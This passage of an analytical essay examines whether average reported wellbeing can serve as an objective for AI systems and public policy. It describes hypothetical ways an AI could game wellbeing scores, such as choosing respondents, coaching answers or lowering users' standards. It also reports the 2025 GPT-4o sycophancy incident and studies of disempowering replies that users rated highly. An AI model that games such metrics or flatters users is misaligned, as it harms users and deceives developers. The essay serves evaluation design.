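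**Choosing whom to ask.** An app that shows its survey only to people who opened it this week leaves out everyone who has stopped using it. A system could also raise its average score by driving away its unhappiest users. Researchers have observed uneven dropout, including in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but it was unintended. Deliberate selection by an AI system remains hypothetical.

A system optimised for a wellbeing score could try to lift people's mood just before they answer the question. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions of an AI model improved people's mood after conversations but made no difference to their emotional health at the end of the month. A developer who optimised for mood straight after a chat would therefore have chosen the warmer versions. However, nobody in the trial trained a model on the mood ratings, and current mood seems to have little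 influence on answers about life as a whole.

**Lowering the standard of comparison.** Frey and Stutzer cite evidence that two thirds or more of the benefit of a higher income wears off after about a year, because people come to want more. A system could raise scores by getting people to want less. A careers assistant might persuade a warehouse worker that ambition makes people miserable and that most people are worse off, after which the worker stops applying for better jobs and reports a higher score.

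If the worker only rates the same life more leniently, only *m* has risen. If they really feel more satisfied, *w* has risen too, on the view that wellbeing is satisfaction, and the objection is Sen's about people who learn to want little. Researchers have not shown that an AI system raises life satisfaction this way. The nearest evidence points in the other direction, since users of the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial became less satisfied with other people, perhaps because their standards had risen.

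An assistant that asks the wellbeing question itself can influence the answer by first reminding users of their progress, mentioning that most people say 8, or seeming hurt by a 4. This is still hypothetical for wellbeing questions, but assistants have learned to win approval for their replies, which is a closely related problem.

### When happiness becomes a policy target

Economists worried about manipulated happiness scores before anyone proposed training AI on them. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer support measuring happiness and signed a call for national happiness indicators, but they oppose having governments try to maximise the average. One of their reasons is that the measurement may not stay the same once politicians' careers depend on it.

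*The use of happiness research for public policy* (Frey and Stutzer, 2011) describes how a government could manipulate a happiness index. It could choose whether to count prisoners, mentally ill people and illegal residents, and how to treat people who don't answer. It could also change the weights of the index's components. If none of that helped, it could publish a new index, because happiness surveys are cheap. The low cost also lets critics repeat a survey that looks rigged, but voters may then not know which of several conflicting figures to believe.

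Their evidence comes from other statistics. In the 1980s, the UK government tied its headline unemployment figure to the number of benefit claimants, so every new restriction on benefits automatically reduced official unemployment. A 1994 review they quote found that all but one of the changes had lowered the count. Before the launch of the euro, several governments, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to appear to keep their budget deficits within the limit of 3% of national income.

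The manipulation of happiness statistics is a prediction based on what governments did to unemployment and deficit figures. *Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) argues that a happiness index is easier to distort than material indicators such as national income. If so, happiness statistics are at greater risk than the record on unemployment and deficits suggests. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) concludes that nobody can trust a national happiness index once it has become a policy goal.

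Governments have an incentive to cheat on both unemployment counts and wellbeing surveys, but how much damage this does depends on who runs the survey. The British unemployment count was easy to change because it depended on who was entitled to benefits. A minister has much less to redefine when a statistical office puts one question, in fixed wording, to a random sample of residents.

Frey and Stutzer also expect respondents to misreport their wellbeing. If unhappy regions received more money, residents would have a reason to report lower scores than they felt. One person's answer hardly changes a regional average, so few people may bother. The incentive is much stronger when an AI system decides what to do for each user based on that user's score. If it gave hours with a human counsellor to whoever reported the lowest satisfaction, anyone who wanted a counsellor could get one by reporting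 a low enough score.

*Enhanced well-being assessment* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) proposes an extended version of the IEEE 7010 impact assessment for AI systems and cautions that metrics "inherently lead to gaming". It bases this warning on experience in public policy and reports no case of an AI developer gaming a wellbeing indicator. It recommends treating indicators as one tool among several, revisiting them regularly with the people affected, and monitoring whether a system is manipulating its users' preferences or making them addicted. It doesn't explain how to measure manipulation, which is the difficult part of that monitoring.

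Officials who redefine unemployment usually know what they are doing, but an automated optimiser can distort a measure without anyone intending it, because it keeps whatever scored well. Action B could win every test a company ran without anyone there knowing why.

### What happened with thumbs-up ratings

Many AI assistants invite users to rate each reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Developers have used these ratings in training, so they are the best available evidence on how well self-reports hold up when a deployed system learns from them. They can't show how a wellbeing score would behave under optimisation, though, because users are rating the assistant rather than their own lives.

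In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

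OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes in the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

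This was OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each change, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

OpenAI's checks before launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy, and none of them tested for it. OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared them with users of the old one, and the results suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' response. The comparison relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on all of these, so the comparison could not show that it pleased them too much.

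A study by Anthropic researchers and others looked at which conversations users rate highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to find conversations with Claude that could disempower the user in one of three ways:

- by distorting their beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory
- by making value judgements for them, such as declaring their partner "toxic"
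- by taking over personal decisions, such as writing messages to a partner that the user sends word for word

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of disempowerment.

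Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people change their minds once they see the consequences, and that a later survey would therefore give a truer answer. The comparison is between different conversations, not between earlier and later ratings of the same ones. Low ratings were also to be expected because the classifier often identified these conversations by the user's expressions of regret.

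The pattern also did not hold for false beliefs. Users who seemed to have adopted a distorted view of reality, and in some cases acted on it, still gave above-average ratings. Waiting before asking for a rating gives people time to regret a message they sent, but they won't regret adopting a conspiracy theory they still believe.

Few users leave feedback, and those who do may differ from the rest. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The finding shows that approval and disempowerment can occur together, but not that the disempowerment caused the approval.

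Another experiment in the same study tested the effect of optimisation. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. The researchers had Claude create 3,600 test conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies, and generated 32 replies to each. They had a preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets of these. The share of disempowering picks hardly changed as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured disempowerment as strongly as the raw ratings suggest.

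This result is mildly reassuring. The preference model had been trained to score replies for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the bias in users' ratings. But it did not reduce disempowerment either, and the AI grader classified the replies inconsistently, which could have hidden a modest effect.

### Scores that a model predicts

Asking users how satisfied they are takes time, and many don't answer. A developer could instead have a language model predict each user's satisfaction. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two common ways of simulating people in surveys. One gives the model a list of background facts, such as age and education. The other gives it an archive of a person's earlier answers and interviews, to create a "digital twin". Months of conversations with a companion chatbot would provide plenty of material for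 the second.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested the first method with World Values Survey data on 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. Four models were given each person's country, income, health, employment, sense of freedom and other characteristics, and were asked to predict that person's life satisfaction score. The predictions were off by an average of 1.57 points for the best two models and 1.80 for the worst, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression.

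The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the same survey, while the language models had no special training for the task. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, and newer ones may do better. The researchers asked the models for a score from 0 to 10, but the survey used a scale from 1 to 10, which may have slightly increased the errors.

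The pattern of the errors matters more than their average size. After adjustment for personal characteristics, reported life satisfaction in different countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. The predictions were too low for Mexico, Colombia and Peru, where scores were high, and far too high for Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Some of the reported variation may come from differences in how countries use the scale, so the flatter predictions may not be entirely wrong about wellbeing. But a developer who treated them as survey answers would badly misjudge what people in those countries would say.

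Errors were also largest for people who had rated their lives at 4 or below, the users whom an evaluator most needs to notice.

When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude that life satisfaction tends to be lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions for four countries there moved closer to the real answers, though a gap remained. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, even though the added text did not mention that region.

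The models also gave too little weight to income and people's sense of freedom when predicting life satisfaction, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four gave too much weight to education. A system that maximised these predictions might steer a user towards another degree when a pay rise or more control over their working hours would have done more for them. The predictor's only input is a description of the user, so a system that helped to write the description could raise the score by changing the text.

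An experiment with fake research papers shows how easily text can change a model's predictions of life satisfaction. The papers claimed, for example, that listening to unicorn voices raises life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion lowers it. Given these papers, three of the models tested changed their predictions for people with either trait, and also for people with traits that only sounded similar and that no paper had mentioned. Nobody has shown a deployed system exploiting this, but a predicted score is easier to game than a survey answer because the system doesn't have to persuade a person.

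### Surveys that the system never sees

The most promising remedy is to keep one measurement out of the system's reach. An independent organisation would draw a random sample of everyone who started using the product, including those who have since stopped. It would ask them a fixed question on random days, outside the product, and none of the answers would go into training. Frey and Stutzer similarly suggest that governments use a survey body as independent as a central bank, with questions not tied to any particular policy decision. They add that nobody has yet tested how well such safeguards work. Havrda and Rakova want governments or non-profit organisations to help build monitoring for AI systems, with control groups to show which effects the systems caused.

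If a system can't predict who will be surveyed or when, it can't choose the people or moments likely to produce high scores, and it can't coach people just before they answer. Random timing also means that a brief lift in mood counts only in proportion to how long it lasts. If an assistant cheers someone up for one hour a day, few of the survey's questions about current feelings will arrive during that hour.

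Secrecy is hard to maintain, however. An assistant that reads a user's email will see the invitation, and some users will ask it to help them answer. Sending the survey by post would avoid the first problem but probably reduce the response rate.

Using an independent interviewer also doesn't correct for lowered standards. The warehouse worker who has given up on a better job will give the interviewer the same 8. Calibration questions, which ask people to rate fictional lives, could detect a change in how people use the scale if they are included in both arms of a trial. They would have to be kept out of training too, because a system could also learn to change those ratings. They can't detect the loss if the worker really is content with less. To detect it, evaluators would have to record what users do, such as whether they still apply for jobs or see their friends.

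Adding measures also creates a risk, because a company with twenty indicators can usually find one that improved and present it as the main result. Naming the main outcome before the trial prevents this.

Independent surveys also need to be large. In the example with actions A and B, the real difference in wellbeing is 0.08 points. Even if the survey removed all of B's advantage in reporting, and life satisfaction had a standard deviation of 2, it would need about 9,800 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing that A is better. A developer could perhaps run a survey that size for a major release, but not for each of the thousands of small adjustments made during training.

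The survey also loses its independence if developers rely on it too heavily. A company that tests twenty versions of its assistant and releases the one with the best result is optimising for the hidden score, only more slowly. Using the survey to block harmful releases, and not to rank acceptable ones, reduces this optimisation. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI made a related commitment to stop a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when its comparisons among users looked good. Keeping that commitment depends on people being willing to act on a doubt they can't quantify. In April 2025 OpenAI's testers had such a doubt, and the company released the update anyway.

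## Arguments for and against average wellbeing as an objective

If a system can raise a wellbeing score without improving anyone's life, it is tempting to conclude that the score should never be an objective at all. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An objective must be comparable between people, responsive to the choices it guides, and hard to game.
2. Average reported wellbeing is not comparable, because people and countries use the scale differently.
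3. It is not responsive, because most products change it too little for anyone to detect.
4. It is not hard to game, because a system can change people's answers without changing their lives.
5. Therefore average reported wellbeing cannot serve as an objective.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but comparability, responsiveness and resistance to gaming all come in degrees. If the first premise requires all three to be perfect, it rules out every objective anyone has used. If it requires only enough of each for the decision at hand, the other premises are true for some decisions and false for others.

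Differences in scale use can reverse the ranking of two countries with similar scores, but they are much less likely to reverse the result of a randomised trial of two AI assistants. Life satisfaction responds clearly to unemployment but hardly at all to a better search tool. A system can game a survey far more easily if it asks the questions itself than if a statistical office asks them.

The argument also assumes that some other objective would do better.

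### How the alternatives compare

Engagement (clicks, viewing time, comments and similar behaviour) is far more responsive than any survey. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) quotes Cristos Goodrow, a vice president at YouTube, whose engineers looked for changes that increased viewing time by as little as 0.2%. They found about 150 in 2016. No affordable wellbeing survey could detect effects that small.

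A system can raise engagement without doing its users any good, because the value of a minute of viewing varies. One person spends it learning to fix a bicycle, and another spends it scrolling when they meant to be asleep. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* similarly notes that high engagement sometimes means people saw something important, but that sensational or extreme posts are engaging too.

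Early engagement figures can be a poor guide even to later engagement. When YouTube stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before the change.

Income is harder to fake than a survey answer, but a pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which tells British officials how to count wellbeing when they compare policies, gives an example in which unemployed young people find work and gain £10,456 a year. Officials multiply the gain by 2.4, the weight for the poorest fifth of the population, and count it as £25,094. Income also needs an adjustment, then, before anyone can compare gains between people. It also leaves out friendship, health and most of what people do in their free time.

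Economists also use stated preferences, which are what people say they would pay for something. The Treasury valued the harm from sewage flooding a home at about £145,000 per property, using estimates by Fujiwara and colleagues (2018) of how flooding affected people's life satisfaction. A stated preference survey gave £101,500. For sewage that stayed outside the home, the two figures were about £16,400 and £7,200. The Treasury attributes the gap to differences in method, since the survey asked about reducing the risk of a hypothetical flood. It also warns that people may answer such surveys strategically to influence a policy, and that question order affects their answers.

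What people choose is often better evidence than what they say they would choose. But as Benjamin and colleagues point out, economists would ideally observe choices made with full information, time to think and no temptation, and nobody ever observes those. Clicks on a feed at midnight are very far from that ideal.

None of these objectives passes all three tests, so anyone who wants to exclude reported wellbeing has to either exclude them all or show that reported wellbeing is worse than the rest. It may well be worse for automated training, where small effects and easy gaming matter most, but this is harder to show for a yearly decision about whether to keep a product on the market.

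### The case for using the average

Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve defend wellbeing as the overall goal of policy in their textbook *Wellbeing: Science and Policy* (2023). They argue that income and health matter because they make people's lives go better for them, but that there is no further reason why it matters that people's lives feel good to them. On this view, income and engagement are at best means to wellbeing, so a government that maximises them is also using a proxy.

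Someone can accept this argument for measuring wellbeing and still reject the average life satisfaction score as an objective. The score is also a proxy, and the argument doesn't show that a particular question measures wellbeing well enough.

*A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) argues that researchers should ask whether distortions in people's scales are large enough to change a conclusion, rather than whether scores are cardinal or merely ordinal. People's scales may be slightly nonlinear or cover slightly different ranges. Random differences in how people use a scale average out in a large sample, so only systematic ones threaten the result.

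Plant also gives a reason to expect the distortions to be small. People who answer a survey usually want researchers to understand them, and they know that everyone else faces the same unexplained numbers. They therefore do best to interpret the scale the way others are most likely to, and the obvious interpretation is that the steps are equal. Someone who treated it like the Richter scale for earthquakes, on which each step represents a tenfold increase, could not expect researchers to understand their answer.

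Plant concedes that this shows what would be sensible, not what people do. Kaiser and Lepinteur's slider task partly supports him, since people's steps were fairly even but not exactly equal. After reviewing the evidence, Plant expects few practical conclusions to change. At worst, he thinks, international rankings would shift slightly and researchers might find that women are happier than men, the opposite of what current data suggest. In *The comparability of subjective scales*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, he called the evidence "thin-ish".

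His defence works best for data that nobody is trying to influence, because a system that searches for whatever raises the score will find the differences that don't cancel out.

Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel make a more practical case in their handbook on wellbeing policy (2021). Governments have to choose between benefits as different as better mental health care and a faster railway. If officials don't use measured wellbeing to compare them, they still have to weigh them, often by judgements that nobody else can check. The handbook explains how to use life satisfaction in standard cost-benefit analysis, and the Treasury has adopted some of its recommendations, according to LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making*.

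### How the Treasury uses life satisfaction

Under the Treasury's method, officials first estimate how much a policy changes life satisfaction compared with what would have happened without it, preferably from a randomised trial. They then value each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £2,600 per person per year.

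When wellbeing captures everything important that a policy does, officials can skip the money value and compare the cost of each WELLBY. The Treasury illustrates this with two invented programmes for patients in deprived areas:

| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 8 weeks | 12 weeks, in groups |
| Cost per person | £2,000 | £550 |
| Gain during the programme | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gain for the rest of the year | 0.6 | 0.5 |
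| Average gain over the year | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Cost per WELLBY | about £3,200 | £1,000 |

Programme 1 does slightly more for each patient, but Programme 2 produces about three times as many WELLBYs for the same budget.

Life satisfaction is usually only one part of the calculation. In the example of the young people who find work, the Treasury takes the £25,094 for income and adds £5,980 a year for the effect of employment on life satisfaction. The £5,980 comes from studies that adjust for income, which avoids counting the same benefit twice. The Treasury also lets officials treat wellbeing as a constraint, for instance by ruling out any design that would seriously damage it.

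The Treasury acknowledges that its method assumes the steps on the scale are equal and a one-point change is the same for everybody. It says officials should not compare scores collected in different survey modes, or use life satisfaction to value benefits too small or uncertain to register, such as a marginal improvement in road safety. It has "almost no confidence" in very small trials that use measures with large errors to test fairly trivial interventions.

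That last warning would apply to many trials of AI products. At £13,000 per WELLBY, an assistant that raised life satisfaction by 0.05 points would be worth £650 per user per year. But if a trial with 500 people per arm found a gain of 0.02 points, its 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about £3,000 per user to a gain of about £3,500. The Treasury also recommends no standard money value for changes in affect, so a developer could not use this method to put a money value on a sleep app's effect on WHO-5 scores.

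The guidance is good evidence that a government can use average life satisfaction as part of an objective without ignoring the measure's faults, but it does not show that the resulting decisions are better. It also does not show that the score would still measure wellbeing if it were used in automated training, because officials compare a handful of options, none of which can learn from the survey answers.

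### What the critics object to

Mark Fabian thinks life satisfaction scores are an unsafe way to judge whether people are better off, because people's standards change. He based this partly on his 2022 study, in which people drew their satisfaction over ten years. Someone who reaches a goal may set a harder one, so their score stays at 7 while their life improves. An evaluator who relied on scores would then undervalue an AI tutor that helped people grow compared with an AI companion that kept them comfortable.

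Fabian's evidence suggests that this happens to some people, but doesn't show how much it shifts an average. Kaiser's corrections for recalibration rarely changed the conclusions about life events over a few years. The objection is therefore most serious for systems that people use for many years and that change their users' goals.

In *Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?* (2015), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argue that a government which respects its citizens may not impose a theory of wellbeing on them, even a correct one. It should promote what each person sees as good for them, such as pleasure or excellence. Haybron and Tiberius call this approach pragmatic subjectivism. They don't oppose wellbeing policy, and think this approach makes it easier to justify.

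Life satisfaction seems to suit their view, because people judge their lives by their own standards. But people can value something that leaves them dissatisfied. A novelist may choose to spend frustrating years writing a good book rather than live contentedly without writing one, and an assistant that maximised her satisfaction would steer her towards an easier hobby. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues found the same conflict in some of the job choices they studied in 2012.

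Haybron and Tiberius wrote about governments, but the objection applies at least as strongly to companies, because nobody elected them. A developer could partly answer it by asking users what they want help with and measuring whether they achieve it. Those results would be harder to add up across people than scores from 0 to 10.

Capability theorists, including Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, judge a life by what a person is able to do and be. Sen compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Two people might both rate their lives at 8 while an assistant manages their money, even though one could still do it alone and the other has forgotten how. This difference wouldn't show in their ratings until the assistant failed or raised its price.

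Nussbaum also lists central capabilities, such as bodily health and taking part in politics. She holds that everyone should have at least a threshold level of each, and that more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Average wellbeing allows such trade-offs, both within a life and between people.

Defenders of average wellbeing can reply that somebody has to choose the list of capabilities and the thresholds, whereas a life satisfaction question lets respondents decide what matters in their own lives. It is also hard to measure a freedom that people rarely use. These are good reasons not to maximise a capability index instead, but weaker reasons against using a few capabilities as limits, such as a rule that users must be able to leave a service and take their records with them.

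### Which faults matter for which use

A measurement problem can make a score unsuitable for one use without affecting another. The assessments in the table are based on the evidence about each problem. "Objective" here means that a system learns from the scores automatically.

| Problem | Monitoring | Comparing groups | Estimating an effect | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven steps | Harmless if most people move in the same direction | Correctable: test whether plausible spacings reverse the order | Correctable: report the effect under several spacings | Correctable: people can set a weight for each step in advance |
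| Personal habits with the scale | Harmless while the mix of people stays the same | Correctable: calibration questions reveal average habits | Correctable: random assignment balances the shifters, and calibration can adjust for the stretchers | Fatal when a system chooses whom to help: one person's stretcher is too hard to measure |
| Language and national custom | Harmless within one country | Fatal for small gaps: the correction is too uncertain | Correctable: run and report a trial in each country | Correctable: never move help between countries on the basis of scores |
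| Changing standards | Correctable in new surveys that repeat calibration questions, but fatal for most old ones | Correctable: calibrate both groups at the same date | Correctable: calibrate both arms before and after | Fatal: a system can raise scores by teaching people to want less |
| Survey mode, order and timing | Correctable: run the old and new methods side by side | Correctable: use the same form on the same dates | Mostly harmless if both arms get identical surveys | Fatal if the system influences the survey |
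| Refusal and dropout | Correctable: follow up some of those who did not answer | Correctable: do so in both groups | Correctable: follow up people who left each arm | Fatal if only current users count: losing unhappy users raises the average |
| Weak response to small effects | Harmless: national surveys are large and look for large changes | Correctable: use larger samples | Fatal for most single features, correctable for a major release | Fatal: each small adjustment would need its own huge trial |

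Most of the fatal entries are in the last column, and several apply only if the system can influence who answers the survey or what respondents expect. Designers can remove some of that influence and still use the survey.

### Stray's proposal

Jonathan Stray's 2020 paper describes how a company could build wellbeing into a commercial AI system. The company would identify and involve the community the system affects, choose a useful measure with its members, use that measure to guide managers or the algorithm, and then evaluate the results and adapt. The community can include people who never use the product. For example, if a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street, its users save time but the residents have to live with more noise. An average of users' wellbeing alone would include the time saved and leave out the harm to residents.

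A ranking algorithm can only choose which posts to put first, but a team responsible for users' wellbeing could drop the algorithm and show posts in chronological order. Stray therefore treats the goals a company sets for its staff and those it sets for its software as parts of one system.

His main example is Facebook. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, and cited research linking relationships to wellbeing. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content and interactions they had found meaningful. It then trained a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions, and ranked those posts higher.

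Facebook also changed which videos it recommended, and estimated that this and related changes cut the time people spent on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. The company was evidently willing to give up some engagement. But it ranked posts by predicting how people would answer a question about interactions. It hoped these interactions would improve wellbeing, and Stray found no public account of whether they did. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported from internal documents that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties turning to outrage to do well under the new ranking.

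### Keeping people between the survey and the system

A safer design uses survey results to inform people's decisions but not to train the system. The well-being assessment that Schiff and colleagues describe works this way. Before each major release and once a year afterwards, a company could review results from an outside survey that includes former users.

People can try to raise a metric as relentlessly as software can, as YouTube's efforts to increase viewing time show. A yearly review limits this only if managers' pay doesn't depend on small increases in average wellbeing.

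A company could also refuse any release that made its worst-off users worse off, however much the average improved. Suppose 5% of the control group rate their lives at 4 or below, which the ONS classes as low. The company might require that a new version not raise that share by more than one percentage point. If the version made no difference, a trial would need about 5,900 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that it met the rule, which is feasible for a large developer. The trial would not detect a severe harm to one user in 1,000, so the company would still have to look for specific harms, such as hospital admissions.

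Nobody appears to have tested Stray's full proposal in a trial. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) came closest in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to keep their normal feeds or to have a browser extension change what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election and tested five ranking algorithms. Some moved constructive posts up or hostile ones down, while others replaced political posts or added reliable news.

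Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five algorithms. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations).

None of the algorithms was designed to improve wellbeing or trained on wellbeing surveys, so the result provides little evidence about what would happen if one were. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. The trial could detect effects of less than 0.04 standard deviations on some other outcomes, so it would probably have detected a large change in wellbeing, but not necessarily a small one.

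These results do show why people should review several measures together. People's experience worsened most under the algorithm that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Adding news also produced one of the two clearest reductions in hostility. Someone has to decide whether that reduction is worth a less pleasant feed, and they can't decide that from an average wellbeing score that didn't change.
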